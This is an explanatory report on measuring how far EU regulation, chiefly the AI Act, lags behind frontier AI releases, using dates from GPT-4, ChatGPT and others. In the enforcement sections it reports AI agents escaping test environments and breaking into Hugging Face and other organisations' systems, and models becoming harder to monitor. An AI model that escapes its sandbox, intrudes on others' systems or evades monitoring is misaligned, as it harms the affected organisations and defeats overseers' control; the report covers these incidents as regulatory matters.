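# Measuring the lag between frontier AI model releases and governance responses

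## What does it mean to say that governance lags behind AI models?

Governance lag in artificial intelligence is the time between an event in the life of an AI model, such as its release, and a public measure that deals with models of that kind. Even for one model and one law, the lag depends on which dates are compared. OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, 692 days earlier, so the lag measured to the proposal is negative. The Act entered into force 506 days after the release, and the Commission could enforce it against the companies that develop such models 1,237 days after the release.

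The arithmetic is right in each case, but the early figure makes the Commission look better than it should. Its 2021 draft contained no rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-4; the Council and the Parliament added those during the negotiations. The 506 days end when the law entered into force, and the 1,237 days end when a developer could first be fined for ignoring it.

A definition that covers all three is short:

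lag = date of the governance response − date of the model event

A governance response is a public measure aimed at the most capable models: a law, an order, a regulator's action or a formal commitment. The lag is the time from a model's release to the response, and it is negative if the response came first. It depends as much on which model is chosen as on which legal date is chosen. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to work through a problem in steps before answering, on 12 September 2024. Measured from that release, the AI Act's lag is −42 days if the response is dated to the law's entry into force, and 689 days if it is dated to the start of enforcement. Lag could also be measured by how much models improve instead of in days, because a regulator falls further behind during 500 days of rapid improvement than during 500 days of little improvement.

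The usual claim about the lag is much looser than this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give a careful version in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts that grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. They write that the capabilities of the best systems "improve significantly month-to-month", whereas a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into practice. The technology can therefore change while lawmakers are still working on a law, which makes it hard to write a policy that addresses new risks and still works after later developments.

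To say that governance lags behind AI models is to say that AI improves quickly and lawmaking is slow, and there is some evidence for both. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour by late 2025, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The EU's AI Act took 1,198 days to get from proposal to entry into force, but 692 of those days had passed before GPT-4 appeared. The lag depends on when lawmaking starts as well as how long it takes, so the two speeds alone don't show how far behind governance is. Governments also have faster tools than major legislation. President Biden signed an executive order with reporting duties for developers of very large models in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4. Faster measures can be easier to reverse, however, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The mismatch in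 speed is best treated as a hypothesis to check against dates.

### From proposal to enforcement

"The law came too late" can refer to any of several steps, which in the EU are years apart. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes a law. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the elected Parliament must then agree on a text. Each first settles its own negotiating position. The Council dates its position on the AI Act to December 2022, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) puts the Parliament's in June 2023, so GPT-4 was released between the two. Negotiators for both bodies then seek a compromise with the Commission in three-way talks called trilogues.

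A compromise reached in the trilogues is not legally binding. Lawyers and linguists still have to check the wording, and the Parliament and the Council have to formally adopt the text. Enactment is the date of that final adoption, when the measure becomes law. The text is then published in the EU's Official Journal and enters into force some weeks later.

A developer may still have nothing to do when a law enters into force, because the law's duties bind the developers they cover only from its date of application. Lawmakers often set this date well after entry into force to give companies time to prepare. Under the EU AI Act, the wait was a year for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. From then on, every provider (the Act's word for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market) had to keep certain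 documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The Commission lists these duties in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

Enforcement, the point from which an authority can investigate or penalise a breach, began another year later. In the year between, the Commission could not fine a provider that broke its duties under the Act. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, can now request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Other parts of the Act take effect later still. In June 2025, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025) gave at least three years from publication until the whole Act had effect,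 and amendments have since moved the last main milestone to August 2028.

Gaining a power and using it are also separate events. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, 27 days after it gained the power to do so. Some concerned the safety and security of models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. These requests are a preliminary step, so anyone who counts only fines as enforcement would need a later date.

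### Frontier models, training and FLOP

The other end of the measurement is the model. Today's AI models are very large sets of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets these numbers. In the first and usually largest stage, pre-training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters when the model's predictions, such as of the next word, are inaccurate. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance through reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Inference is the use of the finished model.

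A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at its release. The definition is relative, so GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 but no longer is. Legislators who want to regulate frontier models have to describe them in words or numbers that stay fixed until amended, even as the frontier changes.

The number they chose counts floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers with decimals. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations in its training. This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which engineers give in operations *per second*. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, show how to calculate the total from the speed. Nvidia's A100, a chip common in AI training at the time, can perform 312 trillion operations per second. A week has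 604,800 seconds, so one chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

The two training compute figures that matter in law are 10^25 and 10^26 operations. At full speed, a single A100 chip would need about 1,000 years to reach 10^25, and 10,000 of them would need a little over five weeks. The same 10,000 chips would need about a year to reach 10^26, which is ten times as large. Real training runs take longer because they do not keep chips at full speed. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about four times per year, and at that rate the largest training runs go from 10^25 to 10^26 in roughly 20 months.

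### Why lawmakers counted training compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which the rules presume that a model's developer should have extra duties. Biden's order set one at 10^26 operations, and developers of models above it had to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. The AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Under *Article 51* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model above that threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places it in the Act's top tier, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also decide to place a model below the threshold in this tier.

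Legislators care about the harm a model might do, which nobody can determine from training compute alone. They used compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A model's capabilities become clear only through testing, and some only once people use it, as the legislators acknowledge in *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's AI Act site. Heim and Koessler add that a company renting out the chips could verify the compute figure without seeing the developer's secrets, and that compute tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. Most importantly, compute gives some indication of capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which more training compute goes with lower prediction error, and lower error tends to go with greater capability.

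Training compute predicts capabilities only roughly. *Recital 111* calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and describes the threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted later. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, because it approximates capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, finds that compute helps to predict average performance across many tasks but is unreliable for predicting performance on any single task.

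Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that such thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler grant that better methods steadily reduce the compute a given capability requires, so a fixed threshold corresponds to more capability each year. But they argue that the threshold should act only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Tests of each model then determine which safeguards its developer needs. This defence holds only as long as dangerous models still tend to be the ones with large training runs, because otherwise the filter would miss them and they would not be tested.

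The second disagreement was over which compute to count. *Recital 111* counts compute for everything meant to enhance a model before deployment, including pre-training, generating artificial training data, and fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. Heim and Koessler would have counted only the large pre-training run. In May 2024 they wrote that fine-tuning usually took around 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. By 2025 Heim had co-written the study for the Joint Research Centre, which cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek had put about 20 per cent of the compute for its model R1 into post-training. Erben and colleagues say that a year earlier they would probably not have foreseen the shift.

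### What reasoning models changed

R1 and o1-preview are reasoning models, which are trained further, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through intermediate steps before answering. GPT-4 starts on its answer straight away. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning replies "sugar cube" and invents a justification for each line. A reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, rules out the pencil and the candle, and correctly answers "coffee bean".

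The extra steps use computation every time somebody asks a question. Inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model, gives developers a second way to get better results, by letting the same model run longer on each problem. Bengio and colleagues use this development as their example of technology overtaking policy, because it may weaken thresholds that count only training compute. The AI Act's total includes the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but not the compute the model later uses to reason for users, no matter how much that improves its capabilities.

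## Which model event starts the clock?

Every lag given so far starts on the day a developer released a model to the public. A researcher could instead count from the end of training, the first use inside the company, the first access for selected outsiders, the release in the regulator's market, the first documented harm, or the day officials recognised the problem. Each date suits a different question, and some are far easier than others to observe from outside the company.

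Counting from the end of training shows how long a dangerous capability existed before any rule covered it. A trained model can do damage even before release if, for example, someone steals it. But a model may have several plausible end dates, because post-training can continue long after pre-training and developers keep refining models after release. Outsiders learn these dates only if the developer publishes them, so a sample based on published dates will include only developers who chose to disclose them.

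First internal use matters because employees can use a model, perhaps to develop its successor, before anyone outside the company has seen it. Rules that take effect when a developer puts a model on the market may come too late to cover that use. The developer also controls the date of first internal use.

Public release is the easiest date to observe because companies announce it and anyone can check it. It is also when the number of users and possible misusers jumps. It is the best default for comparing many models, although it can mislead when access differs between countries or when a developer gives only a few customers access.

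### Release in the regulator's own market

A European regulator may care more about when Europeans could first use a model than about when Americans could. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares the availability in the US, the EU and the UK of 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It also uses public sources to identify the most likely reason for each delay. Relative to the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK. Delays have become less common over time.

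Delays were rarer still for the best models. GovAI checked which model ranked highest at each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. British users never had to wait for the top model. EU users waited once, for 71 days, to use Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's web app, although EU programmers could build the model into their own software from the same day as US programmers.

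Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in the United States on 4 March 2024, and the web app reached the EU 71 days later, on 14 May. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August, 150 days after the US release and 79 days after the EU launch. Counting from the EU launch therefore cuts the lag almost in half. The choice of market makes much less difference to a longer lag. The start of enforcement in August 2026 is 881 days after the US release and 810 days after the EU launch.

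The shorter figures are misleading if regulation caused the delay. A regulator whose rules keep a model out of its market for 71 days would shorten its own measured lag by 71 days without writing any new rule faster. If a company never releases the model there, the clock doesn't start and the case drops out of the count.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. (The 68 cases probably include some models twice, once for the EU and once for the UK, since 11 per cent and 7 per cent of 375 releases are about 41 and 26.) In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing capacity, missing language support or an unfinished product. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, and GovAI thinks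 the EU's higher rate is probably due to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models.

The word "tentatively" is warranted. Companies rarely publish their internal reasons for a delay, and they have an interest in blaming regulators. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, notes that technology companies increasingly cite EU rules when a product arrives late. GovAI had to work from public sources, and it names only the primary cause in each case, which may have had others. The report has not been formally peer reviewed. It covers only four companies, all American, and its percentages give a minor release the same weight as a frontier model.

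GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but the study is limited evidence about the Act's effect, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the period and the Commission could not yet enforce them. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Markeviciute that the regulation behind the delays was mainly the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's 2016 data protection law. For the top-ranked models, the American release date is usually a good substitute for the European one. For Meta's models, or for features that handle images and sound, a researcher should check the local date.

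### Restricted access and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to vetted partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Mondaq (2026), Anthropic restricted access to reduce the risk of misuse and give cybersecurity teams time to adapt. Companies with early access included Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, according to the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026).

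Whether this was a release depends on what the lag is meant to measure. April is the right start for measuring how long a capability was in use outside the developer before an authority could act, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers about four months later. But if the concern is what ordinary criminals could do with the model, the clock did not start in April, because they had no access.

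GovAI found that none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. It discusses Mythos and two OpenAI models separately because they were available only to selected users. If GovAI had counted them as ordinary releases, it would have had to check whether European organisations got access at the same time as American ones, and it might have found that some models were delayed or withheld.

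CEPS suggests another starting point: the release of an open model, one that anyone can download, with the same capability as the frontier model. It estimates that this happens about six months after the capability appears at the frontier, so an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive around October 2026. No company could then restrict access to the capability, so this may be the most relevant date for a government preparing for widespread misuse. However, the date is an estimate, and someone would have to decide which open model counts as equivalent.

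Counting only from public release has two further problems. First, governments may respond while access is still restricted. The newsletter AI Central reports that the White House reacted to Mythos by considering mandatory tests before release. A count from public release would give such a response a negative lag or leave it out. Second, regulation may affect the release date, as it did with data protection. Mondaq notes that guidance on reducing systemic risks under the AI Act suggests staged access and vetted users, and expects other developers to follow Anthropic's example. If they do, public releases will come later partly because of the law, and lags measured from them will shrink. The date when anyone outside the company first gets access is less affected by this problem, provided the developer announces it.

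### Harm and recognition

Counting from the first documented harm shows whether governments waited for damage before they acted, but it is a poor basis for comparison because somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to a particular model and publish the connection. *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, August 2021) recommended a European database of AI safety incidents. Without complete records of that kind, the "first" harm is only the first one reported. The interval between release and harm also changes. CEPS cites the consultancy PwC as observing that the time from a model's release to its use as a weapon shrank dramatically during 2025. Finally, the data would leave out the most successful rules, those that prevent harm altogether, because there would be no harm to count from.

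The day officials recognised a problem is useful for a different reason. It splits the lag into two parts:

lag = (recognition − model event) + (response − recognition)

The lag consists of the time officials took to notice and the time they then took to act. A government that notices late needs better information, but if it notices early and still acts late, the problem is in its procedures or politics. There may be written evidence of when officials noticed, but a document proves only that somebody had noticed by its date. Other officials may have known earlier or remained unconvinced.

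### Deciding which model a law responds to

The time between a model release and a governance measure is a response time only if the model prompted the measure, so researchers need evidence that it did. The first check is whether the measure came after the release, though that alone proves little. The evidence is stronger if the drafters named the model or described its distinctive features, or if a provision missing from earlier drafts appeared after the release. Even then, another model or a long-running campaign might explain the change equally well.

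The AI Act is a good test because its drafts survive and people disagree about what caused the changes. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023, *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* (Volpicelli, 2023) reported that the chatbot was sending European rulemakers "back to the drawing board". *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) also says that ChatGPT caught policymakers off guard and led to significant changes to the Act.

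Risto Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, calls this story incomplete. He argues that critics spotted the gap in 2021, that legislators were already filling it, and that ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore". Uuk was not a neutral observer, because he worked on the Act at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that pressed for rules on general-purpose AI in 2021 and 2022. His account can be checked against the drafts.

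The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 regulated AI according to its use. A system that screened job applicants could face strict duties, while a spam filter would not. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because they have no single use, as critics pointed out within four months. The Future of Life Institute published its position paper on 4 August. Clarke and colleagues, researchers from Cambridge and Valencia, published theirs on 10 August and named GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, as an example. They described a company that adapts a general language model to make decisions in law or healthcare. The draft left it unclear whether the original developer or the adapting company had to meet the requirements. Clarke and colleagues urged the Commission to address such uses "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market".

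Officials had recognised the issue by November 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Slovenia then held the Council of the EU's rotating presidency, which drafts the member states' compromise texts. A Council progress report dated 22 November described a general-purpose system that becomes part of another product while its developer has little or no influence over whether that product complies with the law.

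Under Slovenia's text of 29 November, published by the Council of the EU, selling or using a general-purpose system "should not trigger any of the requirements" of the Act. The duties would fall on whoever gave the system a specific purpose. Uuk rightly presents this text as the first move towards separate treatment for general-purpose AI, but he leaves out that the separate treatment was an exemption. He was harsher at the time, when he and Shrishak complained in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022) that the text failed to address the harms from such systems.

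In May 2022, the French presidency proposed deleting the exemption and giving some duties to developers of general-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) summarises the proposal. The Czech presidency kept such systems in the law, but certain requirements for high-risk AI would apply to them only after an implementing act, a later and more detailed legal measure, had specified how. The employers' federation BusinessEurope still objected that broad rules for general-purpose AI went against the logic of the Act.

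According to the Council of the EU, the member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the Czech text on 18 November 2022 and sent it to ministers unchanged. That was 12 days before ChatGPT's release. Ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December, six days after the release. The member states had settled the text before ChatGPT came out, but anyone who looked only at the adoption date might mistake the position for a remarkably fast response to the chatbot.

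### What changed after ChatGPT

The Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 was much stricter than the Council's text, under which a developer's duties depended on possible high-risk uses and on an implementing act that did not yet exist. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) calls the duties for foundation models perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. The Parliament defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains that developers of such models would have duties even though the models were not high-risk by default. Developers of generative models, which produce content such as text or images, would have extra duties.

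There is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT contributed to this. BIA's *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*, a reprint of the Parliament's press release, names ChatGPT as an example of the systems that would have to disclose AI-generated content. Inquirer's *As AI booms, EU lawmakers wrangle over new rules* (2023) carries a March 2023 Reuters report that advances such as ChatGPT were complicating the negotiations, according to people with direct knowledge of them. Uuk agrees that the urgency ChatGPT created shaped the Parliament's position.

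However, *How the European Parliament discussed AI*, from the German research centre CAIS, gives weak evidence that ChatGPT's launch did not affect the text. It describes a study which found that the stories members told about AI in their debates had largely the same underlying structure after the launch as before. The evidence is weak because members could have kept telling the same stories about security or global competition while voting for much stricter rules.

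The idea that ChatGPT took lawmakers by surprise therefore fits the Parliament's rules better than the Council's. ChatGPT's release cannot explain why EU governments began to consider general-purpose AI, or why the Council proposed duties for it. It probably helps explain why the Parliament wanted stronger duties that did not depend on a later measure. But we cannot know how the Parliament would have voted without ChatGPT, and GPT-4 had also come out three months before the vote.

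Attributing the Council's drafts to GPT-3 is no safer. Clarke and colleagues named that model, but they were outside advisers. The Slovenian text, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), gives examples such as speech recognition, pattern detection and translation, which cover many systems besides large language models. Legislators had noticed general-purpose AI as a category, but that does not show they foresaw how capable a single model in it would become.

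The table gives the lag in days from three OpenAI releases to each draft. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected developers on 11 June 2020, so the lags in the first column start from a restricted release.

| Draft | From GPT-3 (11 June 2020) | From ChatGPT (30 November 2022) | From GPT-4 (14 March 2023) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Commission proposal, 21 April 2021 | 314 | −588 | −692 |
| Slovenian exemption, 29 November 2021 | 536 | −366 | −470 |
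| French proposal, 13 May 2022 | 701 | −201 | −305 |
| Council text approved by ambassadors, 18 November 2022 | 890 | −12 | −116 |
| Parliament's position, 14 June 2023 | 1,098 | 196 | 92 |

If GPT-3 is the right starting point, the French proposal came 701 days later. The progress report of 22 November 2021 shows that officials had recognised the problem by then, so they took at most 529 days to recognise it and at least 172 more to propose duties for developers. The Parliament's position came three years after GPT-3 but only 196 days after ChatGPT, which is quick for a legislature.

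## Which date stops the clock: proposal, enactment, application or enforcement?

None of the drafts up to June 2023 obliged a developer to do anything. The Parliament adopted its position 196 days after ChatGPT's release, as a starting point for negotiations with the Council. A lag measured to that date shows how quickly the Parliament agreed on a position, which doesn't answer the question for most people who ask how long AI companies went without rules.

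A proposal shows that somebody in government thought the subject important enough to draft a text, and it tells companies roughly what may be coming. But it commits a government to little, because a legislature can rewrite, stall or drop it. A comparison based on proposal dates therefore makes governments that pass few of their proposals look more responsive than they are.

Political agreement and enactment both mark a decision, and in the EU they are months apart. Companies can start to prepare once negotiators have agreed on the substance, although a vote could still fail. Enactment is better for comparing countries, because every legal system has a day on which a measure becomes law and few have anything like a trilogue. The AI Act's entry into force, which people often quote instead, adds little because the Act itself set that date at 20 days after publication in the Official Journal.

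The legal duty begins on the application date, and a company that obeys the law without any threat will have changed its conduct by then. For a company willing to risk breaking the law, the enforcement date is the one that matters. If enforcement begins long after application, the law-abiding company bears compliance costs in the meantime that its less scrupulous competitor avoids.

The first use of an enforcement power shows that the authority is willing and able to act, but its date is the hardest of these to interpret. An authority may leave a power unused because it lacks staff, because it fears a political fight, or because every company complied as soon as the power existed. In the last case the rules worked, but a lag measured to the first fine would have no end date.

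### Recognition, decision, implementation and effect

Economists divided policy delays into stages long before anyone regulated AI. Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948) split the delay in responding to a slump or a boom into three parts: from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. Textbooks later divided the middle part into a decision lag and an implementation lag. Friedman worried that a measure against a slump could take effect during the recovery and make the economy less stable.

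The four parts fit the AI Act quite well. If GPT-4's release marks the need for action, and the Council's progress report of 22 November 2021 marks the latest date by which officials had recognised the problem of general-purpose models, the recognition lag is −477 days. The decision lag is 911 days, from that report to 21 May 2024, when the Council gave its final approval and the Act became law. The implementation lag, from then until the Commission gained its enforcement powers, is 803 days. The three lags add up to the 1,237 days between GPT-4's release and enforcement.

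The recognition lag is negative because it is based on early notice of a category of AI, not of what GPT-4 could do. Dating recognition to the spring of 2023 would put that lag near zero and make the decision lag much shorter, but the total would be the same.

No legal date marks the effect lag, because companies can change their conduct before a duty applies or long after. Most large developers had signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models before the Commission could impose penalties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

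The duty to report serious incidents appears to have had an effect before the Commission could enforce it. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. According to a Reuters report of 31 July on Euronext's website, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before they became public. The duty had applied for a year by then, but the Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until two days after the Reuters report.

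This doesn't prove that the duty caused the reports, since a company about to face worldwide publicity might call the regulator anyway. Still, the Act probably had some effect before August 2026, which we would miss if we stopped the clock at enforcement.

### The AI Act in days from GPT-4

The table gives the main dates for the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The third column shows the time since GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023, and the fourth shows the time since the date in the row above.

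| Event | Date | Days from GPT-4 | Days from previous event | What the date shows |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Commission proposal | 21 April 2021 | −692 | – | Attention |
| Political agreement | 9 December 2023 | 270 | 962 | Decision on the substance |
| Final adoption by the Council | 21 May 2024 | 434 | 164 | Enactment |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 506 | 72 | Legal existence |
| Application to new models | 2 August 2025 | 872 | 366 | Duty |
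| Enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | 1,237 | 365 | Power to punish |
| First information requests | 24 August 2026 | 1,259 | 22 | First use of the power |
| End of the transition for older models | 2 August 2027 | 1,602 | 343 | Duty for models already on the market |

Excluding the proposal, the lag between GPT-4's release and the Act ranges from 270 to 1,602 days, depending on which date is used. A supporter of the Act can therefore say that Europe settled its rules within nine months, while a critic can say that it took more than three years before anyone could be fined.

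Of the 1,237 days, 803, or nearly two-thirds, came after the Council had adopted the law and deliberation was over. Lawmakers wrote these waiting periods into the text so that companies could prepare and the Commission could build the office that would supervise them. They could have cut most of the lag without debating any faster, but companies might then have had duties they did not understand, and the office might have been unable to check whether they complied.

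Some evidence suggests that the Commission needed the time. Sorainen (2026), a law firm, reports that the Commission adopted the procedural rules for enforcement on 20 July 2026, 13 days before its enforcement powers began. The rules cover, among other things, how the Commission gets access to a model to evaluate it.

The year between application and enforcement is the most awkward part of the timetable. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) describes the duties in that period as existing "largely on paper". Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, calls the supervision that year very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and says that developers could use the year to prepare. Both descriptions can be true, because developers who wanted to comply had an authority to talk to and the others faced no consequences.

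The last row of the table applies to GPT-4 itself, because the Act gives developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the lag is the time until OpenAI had to meet the new duties for GPT-4, it is 1,602 days rather than 872. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT on 30 April 2025, 778 days after the model's release and 94 days before the duties applied to any model.

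The 872 days are the time from GPT-4's release until the EU had binding rules for new models of that type. This is usually the more useful figure, since lawmakers were not trying to regulate one product. But it would be false to say that GPT-4 itself was out for 872 days before Europe regulated it.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

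The Commission first used these powers 22 days later, on 24 August. Mätzler and *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026) both give that date. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday and the press had already covered the requests by then. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August. The same day, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), an AFP report, mentions the post.

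More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak. It is unclear whether that figure covers every recipient. AFP's report uses it for all the requests, while Mondaq uses it only for the companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission has not released a list.

Mätzler writes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complicated than the title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's top tier, also got questions about their extra duties under Article 55. According to Mondaq, a request under Article 91 must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and the AI Office may evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient.

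Virkkunen described the next steps to four Portuguese journalists in Lisbon on 9 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her account of the August requests for information on how companies used outside experts to test their models and monitored models already on the market. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, all the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing the answers.

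By then the Commission had gone back to two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both about cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. On 6 November, 96 days after gaining its enforcement powers, it asked them more specifically how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

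There appears to have been no fine or formal finding of a breach by early December 2026. The evidence is indirect but fairly good. On 9 November Virkkunen told journalists that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations were possible. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups and their supporters urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines, which suggests that the Commission had not yet started on these. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" the two companies, but the word seems to refer to its questions to them and does not establish that formal proceedings had begun.

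If a fine counts as the first real enforcement, the case is censored, meaning that no fine had been issued when the lag was measured. On 2 December 2026, the lag from GPT-4's release was 1,359 days and still growing.

A lack of fines after four months is weak evidence of reluctance to enforce, because investigations take time and the AI Office is small. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants active enforcement, estimated that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, roughly one for each company that received a request.

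Politics may also slow enforcement. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. By that estimate, the Commission has until about February 2027 to establish a reputation.

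Euronews reports that the incidents also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Many of its duties concern models that a developer has put on the market, and the agent that attacked Hugging Face was being tested. If the Act doesn't cover such cases, the clock for that risk did not stop in August 2026, even though the Commission had all its powers by then.

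An authority can also respond to a problem under a different law from the one being tracked. The AI Act's new ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent began to apply on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission sent requests for information to Google, Apple and Meta on the same day under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Counting all EU action on the problem would give a lag of zero days from the start of the ban, but counting only action under the AI Act would leave out those requests.

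### The Governance Lag Index

With so many possible dates, a single score for the whole process is tempting. Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, a self-published working paper from March 2026, proposes one and calls it the Governance Lag Index (GLI). It uses four dates:

- T_doc, when researchers first document a way in which a technology fails
- T_framework, when somebody publishes non-binding guidance on that failure
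- T_enact, when a legislature passes a law governing the technology
- T_enforce, when an authority is able to impose fines or halt deployment

The index adds up the intervals between them:

GLI = (T_framework − T_doc) + (T_enact − T_framework) + (T_enforce − T_enact)

T_framework appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. So does T_enact. What remains is:

GLI = T_enforce − T_doc

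The dates of the guidance and the law therefore have no effect on the score. Suppose researchers document a failure in two countries in January 2023, and both countries can impose fines from January 2027. One country passes its law after six months and gives companies three and a half years to prepare. The other debates its law for nearly four years, then passes it with immediate effect. Both score 48 months, although only companies in the first country knew their duties for most of that time.

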